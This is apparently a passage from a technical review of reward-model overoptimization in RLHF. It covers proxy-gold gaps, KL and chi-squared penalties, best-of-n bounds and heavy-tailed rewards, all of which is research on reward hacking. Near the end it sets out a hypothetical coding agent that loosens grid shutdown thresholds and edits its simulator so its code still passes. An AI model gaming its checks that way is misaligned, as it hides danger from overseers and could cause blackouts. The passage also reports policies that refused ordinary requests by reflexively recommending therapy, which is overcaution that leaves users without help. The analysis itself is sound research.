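| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't settle whether the right function is √log M or log M. The two fit equally well for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √log M for both larger proxies with exact labels.

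√log M and log M are hard to tell apart over this range because √log M is nearly linear in log M. A straight line between its endpoints differs from it by at most 4 per cent of the total rise. The choice would matter more for extrapolation. If both curves matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the data a thousandfold from 300,000 would add 85 per cent of the observed rise under √log M and 111 per cent under log M.

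Increasing M, the number of comparisons, also increased the number of prompts and training steps. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons and each proxy saw its data once, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of all three changes. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

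The theory also matches the experiment less closely than the fits suggest. The test prompts were new, so the training pairs contained few if any of their candidate answers. Under a literal reading of the theory, p would then be close to zero and the data could hardly help. The proxies helped because real rewards share features. If people always preferred the shorter answer, for example, a few comparisons would be enough to rank every response to every prompt, and the bound would fail. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. Nobody has measured it for a real dataset, so a budget of log(pM) can't yet be calculated in advance.

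The bell-curve assumption is also only approximate. For four test prompts the researchers examined, the gold rewards were skewed towards low values, which usually means fewer very high scores than in a bell curve, but the growth with log M still held.

The main limitation for forecasting a training run is that the experiments didn't train a policy. Both methods chose or reweighted existing responses from the reference policy, which had also supplied the training pairs. Best-of-8,192 is at most 8.0 nats from the reference policy, and reweighting a pool of that size can't exceed 9.0 nats. Reinforcement learning can produce text that would never appear among 8,192 samples. The law also has no term for the reward model's size, although the peak moved with size in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, where the amount of data stayed the same.

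### The source of the comparisons

Two datasets of the same size can support different amounts of optimization. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between responses from their initial models. They trained another on the same number, split evenly among those early responses, best-of-n selections and outputs of policies already trained with reinforcement learning. They then optimized a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

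The newer comparisons were harder for a reward model trained on all the data, which ranked 74 per cent of the early pairs correctly, 70 per cent of the best-of-n pairs and 67 per cent of the pairs from optimized policies. The newer pairs covered the high-scoring responses that a policy moves towards during optimization, so the lower accuracy did not necessarily make them worse data.

An earlier failure in the same project shows why that coverage matters. To find harmful behaviour, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to difficult requests. Policies trained on it gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores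 had reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the middle. The researchers doubted that more comparisons of this kind would help. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response rather than the more harmful one.

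## Why can equal divergences come with unequal errors?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need separate fitted curves because the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization under each. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal KL, best-of-n had gained more gold reward than reinforcement learning and, at larger KL divergences, had lost more of it. The two curves look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward and later peaked at a higher gold reward.

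The paper also reports PPO runs with different KL penalties, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty. A penalized run levelled off at some divergence, with about the gold reward that an unpenalized run had at the same divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. For that reason, the paper's other runs used no KL penalty.

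Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also couldn't explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports RLHF runs in which the gold reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty. This would contradict the earlier finding if the penalty gave a higher gold reward at the same divergence, but the paper compares only final rewards, and early stopping could have produced the same improvement. The mathematics runs with Llama 3 8B come closer to a contradiction, since a stronger penalty reached the same reward at a lower divergence. In those runs, though, the reward was a check against the correct answer, so the proxy and the gold standard were the same.

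### Movement that doesn't change the score

The KL divergence for one prompt splits exactly into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the policies' distributions of proxy scores + average KL between their responses at each score

The last term is zero for best-of-n, which chooses by score alone and so preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. It is also zero for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. It may not be zero for a trained network, because an update that makes one response more likely can also change the phrasing of many others.

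If each of the four blue-sky answers comes in two equally likely wordings with the same scores, a policy that drops one wording of every answer moves 0.69 nats without changing either mean reward. Adding that movement to the policy at τ = 1 gives it the same total divergence as a penalized policy with a τ of about 0.68.

| | τ = 1, one wording dropped | τ = 0.68, both wordings kept |
|---|---|---|
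| KL, nats | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Mean gold reward | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 0.63 | 1.55 |

The policy whose KL came mostly from needless changes in wording is the better one. A KL penalty discourages changes that don't raise proxy reward, so it should increase the proxy reward reached at a given divergence, as Gao and colleagues observed. But it doesn't distinguish real improvements from exploited errors. In their runs, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, and in this example it comes with a loss.

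Responses with equal proxy scores can have different gold rewards. A policy that shifts among them could therefore get worse while its proxy reward stays the same.

### A small divergence and a large loss

A narrow change can also do a lot of damage at low KL. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The reward was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and it ignored whether the answer was right. Three early checkpoints from the 476-step run had these values:

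| Step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the logged KL is per token or per response, but per token is more plausible. By Pinsker's inequality, moving a policy by K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). If the figures were per response, accuracy could have shifted from the starting policy by at most 2 percentage points by step 15 and 6 points by step 45, so the two checkpoints could differ by at most 8 points. The measured difference is 17 points. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5, and at that length the three logged values, read as per-token figures, would be about 0.13, 0.27 and 0.99 nats per response.

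This check isn't conclusive, because the sample is small. The number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 out of 84, a difference with a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent. Sahoo and Shenk also sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, measured KL on training batches rather than the test items, and ran only one seed.

The evidence that accuracy fell is much stronger in the full run, where it dropped from 50 to 7 per cent on 320 other items. The prompt required a final line giving the answer, and the share of responses with a usable answer line fell from 90 to 11 per cent. The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, more than fits in the 256-token limit, so responses grew until they hit the limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens.

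Leaving out one line is a small change in KL terms. If the reference policy omits the line 10 per cent of the time on every prompt, a policy that differs only in omitting it 89 per cent of the time is 1.7 nats away, about as far as best-of-14 sampling. The trained policy must have moved further, since its responses also became nearly twice as long, but the extra length by itself need not have reduced accuracy. The study has limited relevance to learned reward models because its reward is a fixed formula, which has no training data for the policy to move away from.

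### Chi-squared divergence and effective sample size

In KL divergence, a response that becomes a thousand times likelier counts only three times as much, per occurrence, as one that becomes ten times likelier. In the chi-squared divergence, it counts about a hundred times as much:

1 + χ² = the average, over responses drawn from π, of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

In the blue-sky example at τ = 0.5, 1 + χ² is 35.8, of which the padded answer D contributes 35.4.

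χ² also measures how much a developer can learn about the optimized policy from the reference policy's responses. With N labelled reference responses, the developer could estimate the optimized policy's gold reward by weighting each label by its response's density ratio. The effective sample size would be about N / (1 + χ²). At τ = 0.5, 1,000 reference responses give an effective sample size of about 28, because only about 10 of them are D.

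For best-of-n, the density ratio of a response at quantile u is n uⁿ⁻¹, and u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The average ratio under the selected responses equals the average squared ratio under the reference policy, so

1 + χ² = ∫₀¹ n² u²ⁿ⁻² du = n² / (2n − 1)

which is about n/2 for large n. Like the usual KL formula, this assumes that ties and repeated responses are negligible.

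For best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000, the KL divergence is only 10 nats, but 1 + χ² is about 30,000. A hundred thousand reference responses to a prompt therefore provide about as much information about the optimized policy as three of its own responses. This is because best-of-60,000 nearly always picks a response from the top few in every 60,000, and a sample of 100,000 contains only a handful of those.

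Best-of-n is a mild case. At a KL of 10 nats, 1 + χ² is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and best-of-n is not far above that minimum. The optimum under a KL penalty can be far higher. If the reference policy's proxy rewards follow a bell curve, 1 + χ² at that optimum is exp(2 KL), which is about 485 million at 10 nats. At the same KL, the penalized policy has only about 5 per cent more proxy reward than best-of-n (4.47 standard deviations against 4.27), but its 1 + χ² is 16,000 times as large. Ratios like these are also why Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten their importance weights so severely.

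### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

For a single prompt with labels from the reference policy, Tang and colleagues' bound on the proxy–gold gap is √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root mean square error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the same quantity limits what any selection method can guarantee. They call 1 + χ² the coverage, C, and compute it for a good policy that the method is trying to match. If ε is the reward model's root mean square error and C is at least 16, then for every method there is some case where its gold reward falls short of the good policy's by at least

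¼ √C ε

For example, with C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125. More computation doesn't help, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information.

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and R, they prove that the shortfall is at most, up to constant factors,

R C log(R/ε) / n + √n ε

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the target policy's. The second term is the loss from exploited errors. Its form follows from the calculation above, where 1 + χ² is about n/2, so the gap can grow to √(n/2) ε. In some constructed cases, the loss does grow in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

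No choice of n avoids the conflict completely. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best n is about 460 and the guaranteed shortfall is about 0.02, compared with about 0.003 at the ideal rate √C ε.

Best-of-n comes close to the ideal when no response's density ratio under the target policy is much larger than the average. This happens when answers are either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right 30 per cent of the time, the nearest policy that is always right makes every correct answer 3.3 times as likely, so the largest ratio equals the average.

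### Penalizing chi-squared instead

Replacing the KL penalty with β times half the chi-squared divergence changes the shape of the optimal policy. In place of exp(r/β), each response's density ratio becomes

max(0, (r − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio now grows linearly with reward. In the blue-sky example, this penalty with β = 0.3 and a KL penalty with τ = 0.76 lead to almost the same proxy reward:

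| | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Mean gold reward | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Probability of D | 24% | 10% |
| KL, nats | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| 1 + χ² | 6.6 | 3.7 |

The policy with the higher KL divergence has a much smaller gap. Over all penalty strengths, the best gold reward is about 0.27 with a KL penalty and 0.73 with a chi-squared penalty. The example favors chi-squared because the reward model's only error is a large one on a rare response. If the reference policy already gave the padded answer often, the optimized policy could make it dominant without a large density ratio, and a chi-squared penalty would offer much less protection.

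Huang and colleagues turned the formula into InferenceTimePessimism, a method for selecting responses without training. It estimates λ from n reference responses, then accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its density ratio. Unlike best-of-n, it guarantees a level of gold reward however large n becomes. With the right β, its worst-case shortfall matches the ideal rate up to a constant.

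They tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems, and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. The reference policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and the gold reward was whether the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy for GSM8K and MATH, with best-of-n at n = 8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-n |
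|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | 0.9 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 12.4 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

Including MMLU, the new method had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 on GSM8K was worse than not optimizing. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers used the best β for each case but a fixed n for best-of-n. They suspect that right-or-wrong rewards explain the small differences, since best-of-n should in theory do well with such rewards. None of these experiments compared chi-squared with a KL penalty.

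Laidlaw and colleagues did make that comparison. Their theory starts from the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward on the starting policy's behaviour. With each gain measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

In the blue-sky example, ρ is 0.77. For the chi-squared policy in the table above, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.35 in gold reward, and the actual gain is 0.62. For the KL policy, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.08, and the actual loss is just under 0.08. To use the bound this way, a developer would need some gold labels on the starting policy's outputs to determine ρ.

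An RLHF experiment compared chi-squared and KL penalties by optimizing a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With the best coefficient for each penalty, median gold reward over five seeds was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. GPT-4o mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the starting policy at a median rate of 52.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the KL policies. The penalties differed more in how consistent the results were across seeds. Win rates ranged from 52.0 to 54.0 per cent with chi-squared and from 11.9 to 53.8 per cent with KL, where one seed ended in reward hacking.

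The KL penalty in those runs may have been a weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues added the k3 estimator to the loss, where its gradient is that of the forward KL. Differentiating their chi-squared formula gives the same gradient plus half the gradient of the chi-squared divergence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how chi-squared compares with a penalty on the reverse KL, the usual choice with PPO.

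The other four environments involve long sequences of actions. The policy controls cars merging onto a motorway in the traffic task, sets lockdown levels in the pandemic task, doses insulin in the glucose task, and moves a robot that waters tomatoes on a small grid in the last. In such tasks, a penalty can restrain either the choice of action in each situation or the resulting distribution of situations and actions. The table shows the median gold reward for each penalty at its best coefficient, where higher is better.

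| Task | Starting policy | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Situations and actions, KL | Situations and actions, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

When the penalty applied only to actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in three of the four tasks. In the pandemic task, applying KL only to situations gave the best result of any penalty, −10.24. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the tomato task.

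Whether the penalty compared actions or the situations the policy reached mattered more than which divergence it used, most of all in the glucose task. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions diverge little from the starting policy's, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range and the policy faces very different situations. In the RLHF runs, each prompt got a single response, so the two kinds of penalty were equivalent and this problem could not arise.

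## Can the shift, or the gap, grow without bound?

Gao and colleagues' fitted curves for gold reward keep falling indefinitely after the peak. For some reward distributions, even a tiny divergence allows an arbitrarily high proxy reward. Whether training can reach these extremes depends on how far the policy can move, how large the reward model's error can become at that distance, and how much gold reward can be lost.

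### The ceiling on divergence

Since log π(y) is never positive, the KL divergence for a prompt can't exceed the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. If a policy gives all its probability to one response y, its divergence from the reference policy is −log π_ref(y) nats. For a 200-token response whose tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2 nats under the reference policy, the divergence is 400 nats.

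The least likely response that fits within the length limit sets the overall ceiling on the divergence. A language model gives every token some probability, so the ceiling is finite, but it can be very high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso used an automated search to find 133-token texts that a public reward model would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2 Chat, so a policy that always produced it would be about 1,340 nats from that model. Without a length limit there would be no ceiling, because every extra token makes a response less likely. The divergence is infinite if the reference policy's sampler excludes unlikely tokens and the optimized policy produces one of them.

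Published gold-reward curves cover much smaller distances than these. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n curve up to 10 nats. The most heavily optimized policy in Stiennon and colleagues' human evaluations was about 250 nats from its reference policy, but they didn't fit a formula to those results.

Best-of-n has a much lower limit. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times its reference probability. The density ratio is therefore at most n, and the divergence is at most log n. Reaching 400 nats would take more than 10¹⁷³ samples per prompt.

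### The largest error at a given divergence

At a divergence of K nats, the mean of a normally distributed proxy reward can rise by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The same limit applies to the reward model's error, with its own σ, if the error is also normally distributed under that policy. A policy's mean error can then exceed the reference policy's by at most about 4.5σ at 10 nats and 28σ at 400 nats. The limit keeps growing with K, but K has to quadruple for the limit to double.

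A policy reaches this limit only if it selects responses for their error alone, but optimizing the proxy also selects for gold reward. If error and gold reward are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the gold reward, the best policy under the proxy at 10 nats raises mean error by only 2.6σ and mean gold reward by 3.7 of the gold reward's standard deviations.

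The mean error can rise by more than the limit if errors don't follow a bell curve. In the blue-sky example, the error is 5 for the padded answer D and 0 for the others, which gives a standard deviation of 0.50 under the reference policy. At τ = 0.5 the policy is 2.3 nats away, and the mean error rises by 2.93, although the limit from the formula is 1.07. D's error is ten standard deviations above the mean, yet D appears once in a hundred reference responses. A developer who measured the error on 50 reference responses would miss D 60 per cent of the time, and would then estimate σ as zero.

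If the largest and smallest errors are known to differ by W, Pinsker's inequality gives a safer limit of W√(K/2) on the rise in mean error. Once K exceeds 2 nats, however, this is no better than the obvious limit of W.

### The radii that robust methods assume

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well under the worst distribution within a chosen radius of its data. It can protect against the shift that policy optimization causes only if the radius covers the distance the policy moves.

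*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In each round, the current policy writes two responses per prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference between the scores. The robust versions minimize the largest fitting loss over distributions near the batch, with nearness measured by KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or Wasserstein distance (how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other).

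The Wasserstein radius in their theory shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the batch size, so it covers sampling error in the batch. It isn't measured in nats, so it can't be compared directly with a policy's KL divergence.

The practical algorithm for the KL version has no explicit radius. It weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst-fitted pairs. If the losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the reweighted batch is s²/(2τ²) nats from the original, or half a nat when τ = s. A radius of 10 nats would require a τ of about 0.22s. But because the method can only reweight pairs already in the batch, a batch of n pairs can move at most log n nats, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 pairs.

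That limit matters most for methods centred on a fixed dataset, such as the earlier robust versions of DPO that Sahu and Wells build on. Reweighting a dataset of 100,000 comparisons can move it at most 11.5 nats from the original. Policies move about that far in ordinary RLHF, but reweighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks.

Sahu and Wells avoid part of the problem by centring each round on the current policy's responses, so the radius doesn't need to cover the policy's whole distance from its starting point. But the reward model stays the same, and their analysis treats the error in each score difference as noise that averages to zero for each pair. A reward model that always overrates D breaks that assumption, and reweighting the batch wouldn't reveal the error. They also assume that paired responses differ in every relevant feature throughout training. A policy that gives almost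 all its probability to one response per prompt can't satisfy this, because its pairs are nearly always identical.

Their experiments test a different kind of shift. In one, they trained GPT-2 on a reward weighted 10 per cent on an anger score and 90 per cent on a fear score, then evaluated it on every other mixture of the two. The chi-squared version was the most stable. This test changes the reward function, whereas policy optimization changes the outputs and keeps the reward function fixed.

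### High reward at almost no divergence

The σ√(2K) limit fails completely when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(cx) times that probability grows without limit for every positive c.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has a mean proxy reward above any chosen target and a KL divergence below any chosen positive value. The proof constructs such a policy by picking a threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above it to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Each response above the threshold has a reward of at least t, so the mean reward rises by roughly c or more. It remains to bound the KL divergence this change produces.

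Suppose a reference response scores above t with probability 1/t³, and c = 10. The mean reward then rises by about 15 at every threshold in the table. For comparison, the last column uses an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ and the mean rises by about 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail, nats | KL with the exponential tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
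| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, extreme rewards are rare but not rare enough to offset their size, so the divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero. The gain can also grow while the divergence falls. The three researchers plot an example in which the new probability is 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t, so the mean reward increases without limit as the divergence approaches zero.

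The result about gold reward also assumes that gold reward has a light tail. Its mean must then approach its mean under the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero. If gold reward follows a bell curve, its mean can change by at most 0.55 standard deviations at 0.15 nats and by 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. "Catastrophic" therefore means that a huge rise in proxy reward brings no benefit, not that gold reward collapses, because the same bound rules out a large fall at such small divergences.

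The result does not require the reward model's error to be independent of gold reward. To apply it to a language model, the proof assumes that each chosen token has a predictable effect on the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold when a model writes a single response, but the first fails when an agent receives unpredictable replies from users or websites.

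The main objection is that the proof shows only that such policies exist. At a threshold of 1,000, the responses that supply the reward appear once in a billion reference samples, so reinforcement learning would probably never sample one unless smaller gains led training toward it. The researchers expect that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, and gold reward might grow too.

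They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed target. In an informal model, a policy can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once extreme scores supply most of the reward, the policy can lower quality with little loss of reward. This reduces divergence, which leaves room within the target for more extreme exploits.

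They also analyse a procedure closer to best-of-n, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, mean gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from one extreme error. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, mean gold reward rises without limit.

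Under a KL penalty, light tails and independence are also enough for gold reward to keep rising. The error's factor in the weight exp(proxy/τ) then doesn't affect which gold rewards the policy selects, so the policy gets the same mean gold reward as if it had optimized gold reward directly at the same τ.

### The tails of real reward models

The three researchers then measured the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B Chat. An outlier made the result for Starling's scores on random sequences ambiguous, but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light tail.

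A sample of 16,000 responses can't reveal much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and reinforcement learning can go much further into the tail than that, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that produced their best result 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2 Chat, and its mean reward would be less than 0.03 points higher. A normally distributed reward allows a gain of about five standard deviations at that distance, so they found nothing like the extreme rewards at small distances that the theorem needs. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a better search might find text with such rewards.

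A reward over finitely many responses has a largest value, so its distribution cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The researchers acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if its values are large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. A developer can clip the reward to keep it light-tailed, but this is risky when the true reward has extreme values. The researchers give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

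These measurements make overoptimization harder to explain. If reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, gold reward should keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues found that it fell. The researchers who made the measurements think error and gold reward are probably dependent, but they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than public ones.

Dependence can stop the improvement even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses exactly if their gold reward is above 1 or below −1, but adds noise with a variance of 4 to everything in between. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so mean gold reward can't rise much above 1 however strict the selection. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the limit as 0, but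 selection favours the best responses in the middle group, which puts it at 1.)

### A bounded reward and a perfect optimizer

Gold reward can fall a long way even when it has a lower bound. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse an agent that knows its environment and perfectly optimizes a fixed proxy, where the true reward of every outcome is between −1 and 1. They compare it with the best policy someone could choose without any information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained network controlling a robot is an example of such a policy, since the robot would probably just fall over. They expect an agent that perfectly optimizes an arbitrary objective to do far worse than the untrained network, because it would be competent enough to rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

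They call a result catastrophic if its true reward is below some threshold V between these two baselines. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is the mean true reward from optimizing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

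With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. A preference label conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used.

The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether another is. Real reward models do generalize, so Marklund and colleagues extend the result to known groups of outcomes that share a reward, with p now meaning the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. This seems doubtful for broad groups. For example, if "do nothing" were a safe group that an agent could always reach, p would be 1 and the bound would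 fall to 2.3 bits.

The same applies to a language model answering a single known prompt. It can produce any response, so p is 1. The requirement becomes large only across many prompts or environments, and only if information about one helps little with the others. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents that act in the world than to single-turn RLHF.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edit the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes would raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A developer could rule out this particular failure, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

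The result also depends on unrestricted optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed policy if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. This requires that the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist but gives no method for finding them. The theorem also doesn't cover a reward model that developers keep updating as the agent acts.

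### Does gold reward fall without limit?

Gao and colleagues write that in the limit of optimization, the β term in their curves "results in an unbounded loss of utility". This follows from the formulas. With the invented coefficients used earlier, gold reward at 400 nats is below the reference policy's by 10 standard deviations on the reinforcement learning curve and by 60 on the best-of-n curve.

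But no policy can reach the limit where the loss becomes infinite. When response length is capped, the divergence is bounded, and extreme optimization leads to a policy that always gives the response with the highest proxy reward. The policy's mean gold reward is then the gold reward of that response, which could be very low for a real reward model but is still finite. In the blue-sky example, it is −2.

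The best-of-n formula also has little support at such distances, because the data end at d = 3.2 and 400 nats corresponds to d = 20. If gold reward follows a bell curve under the reference policy, the invented best-of-n curve breaks the σ√(2K) limit at about 146 nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and wouldn't break the limit until about 15,600 nats, so the limit doesn't rule out that curve at distances a policy could reach.

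A bounded gold scale limits how much true reward a policy can lose. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which analyses methods for selecting among sampled responses, assumes that true reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, so a policy can lose no more than the reward it started with. The assumption is natural for answers that are either right or wrong. Bradley–Terry scores have no lower bound, but the probability that a response is preferred cannot fall below zero. People would choose a response that scores 10 points below its rival about once in 22,000 comparisons, and lowering its score by another 10 points would hardly change how often it loses.

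Whether the loss has a bound depends partly on the choice of scale. A win rate scores a useless answer and a dangerous one the same if both always lose, so the fact that it can't fall below zero doesn't show that the harm is limited. Gao and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which utility can fall without limit because the proxy leaves out some of the features that utility depends on.

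The gold model's own accuracy is also a problem. It was trained on human comparisons of ordinary responses, and an output hundreds of nats from the reference policy may be as far outside its training data as the proxy's. Its score for such an output is an extrapolation, so a very low score needn't mean that people would dislike the output as much. The score could also be too high, as when the gold model scored the answer about a pothole above the correct one about a sponge after selection from 30,000 samples. Stiennon and colleagues' human evaluations can't show whether quality falls without bound, because a win rate can't go below zero.

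The curves also don't cover policies that deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that such manipulation could come with abrupt changes that break the trends. For a fixed reward model with normally distributed errors, the σ√(2K) limit would still hold, because it applies to every policy. But a policy that deliberately sought out errors could come much closer to that limit. In the example with independent bell curves, the mean error at 10 nats could rise from 2.6σ to nearly 4.5σ, and a curve fitted to earlier policies would not predict this increase.
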